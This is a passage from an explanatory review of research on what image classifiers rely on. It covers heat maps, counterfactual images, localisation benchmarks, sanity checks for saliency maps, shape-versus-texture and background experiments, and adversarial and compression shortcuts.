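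They also measured the share of the evidence for a class that lies on the bird instead of the background, which was 95.0% for DINO-QPM and 42.6% for the linear classifier. Part of the improvement comes from another design choice, a penalty on features that respond in many places. It is also uncertain what a highlighted beak means, because each patch's output in a vision transformer can include information from the rest of the picture. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that their classifier needs this wider information, since it did worse with versions of DINOv2 and DINO whose patches contained little of it. Feature 24 may therefore be located at the beak but depend partly on the rest of the bird. Changing only the beak in a photograph would show whether it does.

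### Changing one class into another

Counterfactual images make changes of this kind. They start from a real photograph and alter it just enough for the classifier to choose another class, ideally leaving everything else as it was. A good counterfactual shows how two classes differ and tests whether the classifier uses that difference.

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) introduced a method called StylEx in *Explaining in Style*. They trained an image generator using the classifier they wanted to explain. The generator had to reproduce each photograph so that the classifier gave the copy the same probabilities as the original, so it could not leave out details that affected the classifier's output. The generator represents a picture as a list of numbers, many of which each control one visible trait. StylEx changes these numbers one at a time across many pictures and ranks them by their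 effect on the classifier's output.

For a classifier that tells cats from dogs, the traits with large effects included the shape of the pupils, folded or upright ears, and an open mouth. People could recognise all the traits. Unlike the pupils and ears, the open mouth is closer to an accident of photography than a feature of the animal, since cats can open their mouths too, but dogs do so more often in pictures.

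StylEx can vary traits separately only if its generator has learned to do so. If dogs with folded ears also tend to have longer snouts in the training pictures, one number may change both, and the experiment can't separate their effects on the score. A trait that the generator does not represent will never appear in the results. This is a milder version of the problem with image priors, because StylEx measures the classifier's response to each change.

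Newer methods use diffusion models. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, add noise to a photograph and then remove it, while gradients from the classifier push the picture towards the new class and a penalty keeps it close to the original. The method works for ImageNet classes and does not need a new generator for each classifier. However, an ordinary classifier's gradients tend to produce changes that mean nothing to people. The team therefore used the gradient of a second, adversarially trained classifier, adjusted to stay within a fixed angle of the gradient of the classifier under study, so that each step should still raise that classifier's score for the new class.

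The second classifier makes the results easier to recognise, but it is then harder to tell where their features came from. If a leopard's spots appear on a cheetah, they may come from the classifier under study, from the second classifier or from the diffusion model's knowledge of leopards. The change in score shows that the edit as a whole affects the classifier under study, but finding out which part was responsible would require changing the parts one by one.

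## Heat maps and covered-up images

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph to find out whether their network recognised the object or relied on its surroundings. At each position, they recorded the network's top answer, the probability it gave to the correct class, and the activation of the fifth-layer channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. Plotting the probabilities by position gives a heat map showing which regions most affect the classifier's score.

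### Covering a face or a wheel

One photograph showed a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. The network classified it as "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but as "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. The classification may have changed without the ball's logit rising. Suppose these are the only two classes, and the logits are 5 for the dog and 3 for the ball, which gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. If covering the face lowers the dog's logit to 2 and the ball's stays at 3, the ball's probability rises to 73%.

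In two of the three examples from the same test, the most active feature was not the one that mattered most to the classification. In the photograph of a car, the lettering excited the strongest channel, but the wheel mattered most. In a photograph of several objects, the strongest channel responded to faces, but the classification depended on a dog. Zeiler and Fergus attributed this to the classifier's use of many channels at once.

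This can happen because a channel's influence depends on the weights that follow it as well as on its activation. If the lettering channel has an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.1 for "car", it adds 1 to the logit. A wheel channel with an activation of 4 and a weight of 1 adds 4. (In the real network, two more layers come between these channels and the logits, so the calculation is less direct.)

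Covering one part of a photograph at a time can miss evidence when the parts left visible still strongly support the same category. Suppose a car photograph has two independent cues, each adding 3.86 to the log-odds of car over dog, as the wheel did in the earlier example. Together they give "car" a probability of 99.96%. Covering either one removes half the evidence but lowers the probability only to 97.9%, so the heat map would barely mark either cue.

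### The same eye in five dogs

Zeiler and Fergus also used covering to test whether the network treats an eye as the same part in different photographs, although no label had ever mentioned eyes. They chose five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. For photograph $i$ and layer $l$, they calculated

$$\epsilon_i^l=x_i^l-\tilde{x}_i^l$$

where $x_i^l$ is the list of activations for the original photograph and $\tilde{x}_i^l$ the list for the covered one. They kept only the signs of these differences, which show whether each activation fell or rose, and counted how often the signs disagreed between two dogs. A low score means that covering the part had a similar effect on every dog.

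In layer 5, the scores were 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen regions. In layer 7, the last before the class scores, they were 0.069, 0.068 and 0.069, compared with 0.073 for random regions, differences well within the margin of error. Zeiler and Fergus suggested that the upper layers might be separating breeds of dog. This would fit the argument that traits shared by all the categories cancel out, since every breed has eyes.

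The scores are weaker evidence for that guess than they seem. The scores for the eyes hardly changed between the two layers. The gap closed mainly because the score for random regions fell, which means layer 7 responded more consistently to covering any part of the dog. With only five photographs, the layer 5 result is more useful. It suggests that the network represented parts of a dog's face as parts, which would not be expected of a classifier that matched only overall colour or texture.

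### Two ways to draw the map

Sliding a square across a photograph means running the network once for every position. Simonyan and colleagues needed only one backward pass. Their saliency map approximates the classifier near one photograph $x_0$ by a weighted sum of the pixels and shows the size of each weight:

$$M_{ij}=\max_{k}\left|\frac{\partial o_c}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right|_{x=x_0}$$

Here $o_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and $x_{ijk}$ is the value of colour channel $k$ (red, green or blue) at row $i$ and column $j$. If a pixel's derivative is 0.5, raising its value by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.05. The map therefore shows how the logit responds to tiny changes in pixel values, which can differ from how it responds to removing a whole wheel. The map also uses a single logit, so Srinivas and Fleuret's objection applies to it.

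Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, changed the network itself to make the map easier to calculate. They removed the fully connected layers and averaged each map in the last convolutional layer over all positions, then calculated the logits directly from these averages. Leaving out constants, the logit of class $c$ is

$$o_c=\sum_k w_k^c\sum_{u,v}f_k(u,v)=\sum_{u,v}\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c f_k(u,v)}_{M_c(u,v)}$$

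where $f_k(u,v)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(u,v)$ and $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$. The two sums can change places, so each position has its own share of the logit, $M_c(u,v)$. These shares form the class activation map. Unlike a saliency map, it adds up exactly to the score.

The maps highlighted the animal's head for "briard", a breed of dog, and for "hen". They highlighted the plates at the ends of the bar for "barbell". In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part. One would expect this if the network uses different traits of the same building as evidence for different classes.

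### Finding a whole dog from the word "dog"

Researchers have tried to use heat maps to locate objects without needing boxes drawn around them in the training photographs, a task called weakly supervised object localisation. This also gives a rough measure of how much of the object a classifier uses. A box drawn around the highlighted region should fit a dog if the evidence for "dog" came evenly from the whole animal, but it would be too small if the evidence came mostly from the head.

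The usual test counts a box as correct if its intersection over union with a hand-drawn box is at least 0.5. If a dog's head took up a quarter of the hand-drawn box around the dog, a box around the head alone would score 0.25 and fail.

Simonyan and colleagues thought their maps might capture only the most discriminative part of an object, so they extended the highlighted region to neighbouring pixels of similar colour before drawing a box. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from boxes. An error here means that none of five guesses had both the right class and a good enough box. On the 2014 challenge data, Zhou and colleagues reached an error rate of 37.1% with a network based on GoogLeNet and some hand-made rules for choosing boxes, compared with 26.7% for GoogLeNet trained with boxes.

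Zhou and colleagues thought averaging would encourage a network to find the full extent of an object, because every part that activates a channel raises the average. If the network used only the largest activation, one part would be enough. The two designs had almost the same classification error (35.0% and 35.6% with one guess), but averaging gave a slightly lower localisation error (43.0% against 45.3% with five guesses). So a network can find somewhat more of an object without classifying it noticeably better.

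Singh and Lee (2017), in *Hide-and-Seek*, tried to make the network rely on more than the head by hiding parts of the training photographs. They divided each photograph into a grid, for example 16 squares of 56 by 56 pixels, and hid each square with a probability of one half. They made a new random choice each time they used the photograph, so the network sometimes had to recognise a dog from its legs and tail. They filled the hidden squares with the average colour of the training set and tested the network on complete photographs.

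When AlexNet was given the true class, the share of correct boxes rose from 54.9% to 58.7%, and the maps began to include animals' bodies and a squirrel's tail. Classification accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.7%. GoogLeNet showed the same changes, but smaller. Singh and Lee suggested that accuracy fell because the networks had never been trained on a complete photograph and might not have learned how some parts relate to each other. Their results suggest that the extra parts carry usable information about the class, but that a normally trained network hardly needs it. This matches the theory that learning slows once one feature classifies most photographs correctly.

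Other methods find the most important part, erase it, and search again. In adversarial erasing, researchers train a series of networks, each to find parts that the earlier ones missed. ACoL uses a single network with two classifiers, one of which works without the regions that most strongly activate the other. ADL drops the most active regions during training and needs no second classifier. By 2019, methods of this kind had apparently raised localisation accuracy on a standard set of bird photographs from 49.4% to 62.3%, counting a photograph as a success only if the network also classified it correctly.

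### The improvement that disappeared

In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), Choe, Oh and colleagues suspected that much of this progress came from tuning. Every method needs a threshold above which a point on the map counts as part of the object, and researchers had often chosen it by looking at the test results. Choe and colleagues tuned every method on the same small set of photographs, with objects marked by boxes or outlines. They tried 30 combinations of settings for each method and scored the maps at their best threshold. The experiments covered three network designs and three datasets, and took about 9,000 hours of graphics processor time.

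The table gives averages over the three designs. The first two columns show the percentage of correct boxes. The third shows a score for individual pixels over all thresholds, because the OpenImages photographs came with exact outlines.

| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Class activation mapping | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 63.4 | 70.7 | 57.8 |
| ACoL | 62.1 | 68.2 | 58.4 |
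| ADL | 62.1 | 70.8 | 58.2 |
| Blob in the centre | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| Trained on the tuning set | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

Averaged over all three datasets, the best of the later methods beat class activation mapping by only 0.2 points. Placing a blob in the centre of every picture, which involves no learning, scored only 11 points below class activation mapping on ImageNet, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. A network trained directly on the few tuning photographs did better than every method that used them only for tuning.

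One example shows how the earlier gains could arise. For a photograph of a duck, class activation mapping produced a sharp peak on the face, while Hide-and-Seek and ACoL spread the high values over the body. At a fixed threshold, the spread-out maps gave larger boxes. With the best threshold for each map, the boxes were about equally good. The classifier therefore seemed to ignore the body partly because the threshold was too high to show weaker evidence there. The head may still supply most of the score, but it is too strong to say that the classifier uses only the head.

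Choe and colleagues also proved that the task can be impossible even for a classifier with the right probabilities. Suppose 60% of image patches showing water come from duck photographs, but only 40% of patches showing webbed feet do, because the feet are usually under water or belong to other birds. Any threshold that includes the feet also includes the water. A poor box can therefore result from either a shortcut in the background or a narrow focus on the head, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. The researchers suggested adding photographs of ducks with visible feet and of water without ducks.

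They made a related suggestion about the bird dataset, where most random combinations of settings did worse than the central blob. Since every photograph shows a bird, the network has to find only the parts that distinguish the species. They expected adding photographs without birds to help. If so, the highlighted region would depend on the list of classes, as the likelihood-ratio argument implies.

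Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that localisation on the bird photographs was typically best early in training and then got worse, while classification kept improving. A network that gradually concentrates on the most useful parts would behave this way. But Choe and colleagues had seen localisation fluctuate so much early in training that they regarded the peak as noise, so this evidence is weak.

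### Vision transformers in 2025 and 2026

In *TS-CAM* (2021), Gao, Wan and colleagues blamed the incomplete maps on convolution rather than on training with class labels. A convolutional filter covers a small neighbourhood, so the network builds its answer from local pieces. In a vision transformer, a mechanism called attention lets every patch use information from every other patch. Gao and colleagues multiplied a map of the evidence for one class by a map of the network's attention to each patch. On the bird photographs, 87.7% of their boxes were correct, compared with 56.0% for class activation mapping on VGG16, a convolutional network.

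Tuning may explain about half of that gap, since Choe and colleagues got 71.1% from a VGG network at the best threshold. The attention map is also the same for every class, so it can highlight the whole bird without showing that the score for one species depends on all of it.

Transformers have not solved the problem. Their maps cover most of the object but often spill into the background, according to *Pro2SAM* (2025). Sabaghi and Oramas (2026) write in *TriLite* that incomplete coverage largely persists despite years of attempts to fix it. Their method does not change the weights of DINOv2, the network that learned without labels. It trains a small module to sort the patches into object, background and ambiguous. The training rewards the module when the object patches reveal the class and penalises it when the background patches do.

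With this module, 77.9% of the boxes on ImageNet and 98.5% on the bird photographs were correct. Sabaghi and Oramas also compared two transformers of the same design, both trained on ImageNet. The one trained without labels reached 73.2% on ImageNet, and the one trained with labels reached 71.7%. If the second network had learned only a few striking parts from the labels, the difference would probably be larger. But the module learns to find any patches that carry information about the class, so these figures measure how much of the object a network represents. A separate part of the system classifies the image, and it may use much less of the object.

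### A place is not a trait

A heat map that highlights a wheel doesn't show whether the classifier responds to its round shape, the dark rubber or the shiny hubcap. A class activation map shows only the sum of the channels' contributions at each location, so a value of 4 at the wheel could come from one channel for round rims that adds 4, or from a channel for rubber and another for metal that add 2 each.

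A covered photograph also differs from anything in the training set. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out pixels pushes a classifier's answers towards unrelated classes and makes it harder for the classifier to use the parts still visible. For this reason, LIME, a popular method that explains a classifier by hiding pieces of a picture, produced explanations indistinguishable from random ones. In Zeiler and Fergus's Pomeranian example, the same grey square left the answer unchanged almost everywhere else, so its presence alone cannot explain the switch to "tennis ball". However, a square over a face might still look like an object to the classifier.

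Researchers can leave covered patches out of a vision transformer's input, because the network takes a list of patches and doesn't need a complete grid. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that this greatly reduced the problem. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples where transformers still gave the right answer after losing patches, while ResNet-50 mistook the masked pictures for other plausible classes.

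For convolutional networks, one alternative is to fill the gap with realistic content from an image generator, as *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends. This brings back the difficulty with image priors. If the generator replaces a wheel with a bush, the score may change because the wheel was removed or because the bush was added.

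### Maps that survive random weights

A heat map can also look right without depending on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the class scores down. The network soon can no longer classify images, so a map that explains its decisions should change.

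When the network's weights were randomised, plain gradients changed, and so did the maps from Grad-CAM, a close relative of class activation mapping that uses gradients to weight the channels. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, produced nearly the same picture even when all the weights were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without having learned anything about classes. The same doubt applies to deconvolution, because Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that both methods partly reconstruct the input picture.

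Two other methods gave a mixed result. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, and the other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights. But the signs of the maps' values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, and this change could not be seen from the outline alone.

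In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. A network cannot learn what distinguishes a zero from other digits using random labels, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit.

The choice of pictures may be partly to blame. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so the maps for a trained network and a random one could both reasonably highlight it. They created tasks where the correct map for the trained network would differ from the random network's map. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso after training, but highlighted both objects when the weights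 were random. The method therefore responds to the weights in at least some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld agreed that a map should depend on the model, but concluded that the test may be so easy to pass that it doesn't show which methods are better.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Pure noise would score very well, because two noisy maps have nothing in common, and the gradients of deep networks are noisy. Binder and colleagues instead blurred the regions that each map marked as most important and measured how much the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients on this test. They acknowledge that the test has a weakness, since blurring also produces unusual pictures.

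They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. The lower layers still respond strongly to a fish's outline and weakly to the surface of a lake, and strong activations tend to outweigh weak ones, whatever random weights come next. They proved that if one group of channels is at least five times as active as another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 6%. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. ResNet-34's class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, so an accurate map should have stayed partly the same.

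Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect a map at all. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. Researchers still use the test, with some changes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies the layer-by-layer version but omits one of the original similarity measures because of Binder and colleagues' criticism.

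## Experiments that change the cues in the image

To find out whether a classifier recognises a cat by its outline or its fur, researchers change one cue and leave the other alone. A heat map can't show which of the two the classifier uses.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on images that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another. They gave a cat the skin of an elephant using style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. ResNet-50, one of the networks, gave the original photograph a 71.1% probability of showing a tabby cat, and a close-up of the skin an 81.4% probability of showing an Indian elephant. For the combined picture, its top answer was Indian elephant, at 63.9%, and none of its top three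 answers was a cat.

They made 1,280 such pictures from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, covering 16 everyday categories. All four networks in the study had classified every source photograph correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score is

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that name the category of the shape and $n_t$ the number that name the category of the texture. Other answers don't count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet's was 42.9%, GoogLeNet's 31.2%, ResNet-50's 22.1% and VGG-16's 17.2%.

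Geirhos and colleagues wanted to test the common account that a network combines edges into wheels and windows, and those into cars. They cite Zeiler and Fergus's pictures as evidence for that account. Their explanation for the texture bias was that classifying ImageNet photographs hardly requires anything more than texture. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain the outline of a car, ranked the right class in its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

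"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" describes a version of ImageNet in which every image was repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer separated the classes. When trained and tested on the repainted images, a network that sees only small patches of each image reached 10.0% top-5 accuracy, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81% after this training, although its design and the labels were the same as before. This is what one would expect if the loss rewards the use of any feature that separates the classes.

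### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this reading in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). The textures in the conflict pictures also carry colour and bits of outline, so a network that answers "chair" may have recognised part of a chair. Style transfer also spreads the texture across the whole picture, while the shape takes up only part of it. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

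An experiment in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about the background. Removing the texture outside the object, without changing the networks, raised the measured shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures did.

A conflict between shape and texture also shows only which cue is stronger, not how much the classifier depends on it. Suppose a classifier has to choose between cat and elephant, and in an ordinary photograph the cat's shape adds 4 to the log-odds of cat and its fur adds 5. If elephant skin replaces the fur and subtracts 5, the log-odds are 4 − 5 = −1. The classifier answers "elephant" every time, and its shape bias is zero. But if someone smooths the fur away instead, the shape alone still gives "cat" a probability of 98%, so the classifier hardly depends on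 texture when the cues don't conflict.

Burgert and colleagues measured how much classifiers depend on shape, texture and colour. They altered one property at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories and divided the accuracy on the altered pictures by the accuracy on the originals. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into squares and shuffled them. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and to remove colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written names instead of icons. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

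| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
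| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Some researchers concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. This would be consistent with the wheels and windows in the visualisations, which are neither textures nor overall outlines.

The tests in these columns are not equally severe, though. In Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, a texture filter with nearly the same settings left about half of the texture, whereas the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that relied equally on texture and shape would therefore lose more from the shuffle. Shuffling also adds hard edges that ordinary photographs don't have. Some modern training methods alter pictures in similar ways, which may have prepared the newer networks for the test.

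Comparing rows within a column is safer. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about 20% of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, while people lost about 2% of theirs. So this network depends on texture more than people do, but much less than a shape bias of 22% suggests.

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. Compared with training on everyday photographs, the network relied more on colour for the medical images and more on texture for the aerial and satellite images. Fields and residential areas have few distinctive outlines, so the greater reliance on texture also seems to result from which cues distinguish the classes.

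*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises both designs for reporting ratios. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. This matters for the conflict pictures because most are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither.

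Kim and colleagues show shapes and textures in separate pictures. They score the network on each set by the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the position of the right class in its ranking of all classes. Texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score on this test, compared with 0.77 on pictures where the two cues conflict. But they had chosen ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as brain coral, partly so that networks could recognise them. This selection makes a roughly even result less surprising. The result indicates that ResNet-50 can use either cue where that cue is distinctive, but it doesn't show which one the network uses for other categories, such as cats.

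### Newer networks and models that take instructions

Researchers continue to use conflict tests despite the dispute. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks still rely mostly on texture when tested on a set of small conflict pictures, and that adding language to their training shifts them towards shape.

In vision-language models, an image network passes its output to a language model, so people can ask about a picture in words. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested such models on the original conflict pictures in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024). When the models had to choose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. A version of CLIP that many of them use as their image network scored about 60%. Changing only the wording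 of the question could lower a vision-language model's score to 49% or raise it to 72%.

In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to seven other conflicts and collected ten human answers for every picture. One kind of picture combined the coarse structure of one object with the fine detail of another. People named the object with the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, InternVL3.5-8B 60.4% and Gemma-4-12B 44.1%. Another kind had the name of a different object printed across the picture. Gemma-4-12B named the pictured object 93.4% of the time, more often than people (67.5%) or InternVL3.5-8B (56.7%).

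Instructions worked for some cues but not others. When asked for the printed word, all four of the models reported in detail gave it at least 98% of the time. When asked about coarse structure, Gemma-4-12B improved only from 44.1% to 56.5%. Some instructions may have failed because the language model didn't receive the cue in a usable form. Probes showed that several of the cues for which instructions didn't work were hard to read from the image network's output.

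The team then trained a few extra inputs for the image network without changing its weights. These inputs raised the tested models' use of the chosen cue to between 87% and 99%, both for coarse versus fine structure and for foreground versus background. The image network could evidently extract these cues but did not normally pass them on clearly. So a weak probe result at the output doesn't show that a network can't detect a cue.

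### Swapping the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them on to other backgrounds. They grouped the photographs into nine broad classes, including dog, bird, vehicle and fish. Some composites had a background from another photograph of the same class, and others had one from a random class. The cutting and pasting affects both kinds equally, so the difference in a classifier's accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background.

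A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, 82.3% of the composites with a background from the same class, and 76.3% of those with a random background. Replacing the original background with another from the same class therefore lowered accuracy by almost 14 points, and using a random background instead lowered it by 6 more. Comparing only the originals with the random-background composites would have wrongly attributed the whole 20-point drop to the background's class.

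For a ResNet-50 trained only on the nine broad classes, the gap was 14.3 points. Preliminary experiments by Xiao and colleagues supported neither of two possible reasons why a network trained on 1,000 fine classes might rely less on backgrounds. One is its larger amount of training data. The likelihood-ratio argument suggests the other, which is that lawns help to separate dogs from fish but not one breed from another, so they might be less useful to a network with fine classes.

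Backgrounds carry information about the class. Networks trained only on backgrounds were right 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. By choosing the most misleading background for each object, Xiao and colleagues could make a network answer with the background's class for 87.5% of the objects. This is a worst-case figure and doesn't measure how often backgrounds mislead networks in ordinary use.

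More accurate networks tended to extract more information from backgrounds and also to be less easily misled by them. Better networks therefore seem to learn more about both the object and its surroundings, rather than only one of them. Training on images with random backgrounds reduced the dependence on backgrounds. It raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy on the original photographs, where the background is useful evidence.

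### When two cues predict equally well

Nobody knows exactly how well each cue predicts the label in ordinary photographs, but Hermann and Lampinen could set this themselves in their artificial images. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, a probe recovered colour better than shape from the trained network. When they paired shape with texture, a probe recovered shape better. In each pair, a probe could already recover the same cue better from the untrained network.

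AlexNet and ResNet-50 therefore favoured shape over texture in this experiment, although the same two types of network had favoured texture in the conflict pictures. The two results do not contradict each other, because the artificial textures were harder to read from an untrained network than the shapes were. The new result is evidence against a built-in preference for texture that applies to all pictures.

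A network can rely more on an easier cue even when that cue is less reliable. In another test, each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. One half contained a cue that a single layer could detect, and the other half a cue that required combining several values. The harder cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the network already relied more on the easier one when it matched only 80% of the time. A probe could reliably recover the harder cue only when the network used it, and a more powerful, nonlinear probe did little better.

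In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They conclude that over-reliance on available cues is a basic characteristic of deep nonlinear networks, which agrees with work on simplicity bias.

A network may learn an object that it seems to ignore, provided that the shortcut contradicts the label in a few training pictures or the object is not too much harder to recognise than the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet from scratch on Shah and colleagues' pictures, in which a handwritten digit sits above a second image. When the digit always matched the label in training, the network got 0% right on the worst combination of digit and second image. A new linear classifier could still recover the second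 image well from the network's features if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well if it showed a car or a truck. When the digit contradicted the label in 1% of the training pictures, the classifier could recover the cars and trucks with high accuracy too.

### Features that people cannot see

People can name all the cues described so far, but nothing in the loss favours such cues. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for features that separate categories but that people can't see. They started from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer.

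They define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to a picture $x$, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho$$

for some $\rho>0$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. It is robust if it remains useful after an adversary has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each picture:

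$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

for some $\gamma>0$. Suppose that a feature averages +0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs. It is useful, with $\rho=0.2$. If an imperceptible change can shift it by 0.5 in either direction, the second average is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the feature is not robust. A network that uses it will classify ordinary photographs better but will also be easy to fool.

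Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in real photographs. They took each training picture, such as one of a dog, and picked another class at random, such as cat. They altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the picture as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, the altered pictures looked mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

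The new network got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs from ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it got 87.9%, compared with 96.6%. If the pixel changes had been meaningless quirks of the network that produced them, the new network could not have learned to recognise real cats from them.

The changes might have carried faint traces of visible features, such as a hint of a cat's ears, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a separate analysis that found a small effect of this kind. But such traces can't explain the results of another version they ran, in which all images of a class got the same wrong label, so that every dog became a "cat". A network that learned visible features from these pictures would label ordinary dogs as cats, yet accuracy on ordinary photographs was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

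A feature can therefore separate the classes in new photographs and still be invisible to people. Ilyas and colleagues conclude from this that visualising with an image prior may hide features the classifier uses. Adversarial training gives clearer pictures by making the network less likely to use such features.

It is less certain what the invisible features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many respond to small pieces of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, people might still recognise the feature even though they can't see the change to it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter standard, arguing that if these features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out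 that some adversarial examples use no feature of the data and only exploit blind spots in one network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this, and their experiment doesn't depend on every adversarial example having the same cause.

Some invisible features come from the camera or the software that saved the file. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the traces that JPEG compression and camera settings leave in the pixels. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class and varied how often the pictures in a class used it. The stronger the link between class and setting, the more ResNet-50's answers depended on compression. With a strong link, its accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed in the same way as the training set. It also became better at detecting resizing and the make of the camera, although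 the researchers had linked neither to the classes.

Ordinary datasets also contain weaker links between compression and class. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version, and networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression. Unlike whiskers, a compression setting has nothing to do with the animal, so the link is clearly an accident of the dataset, and no one would find it by looking at the pictures.

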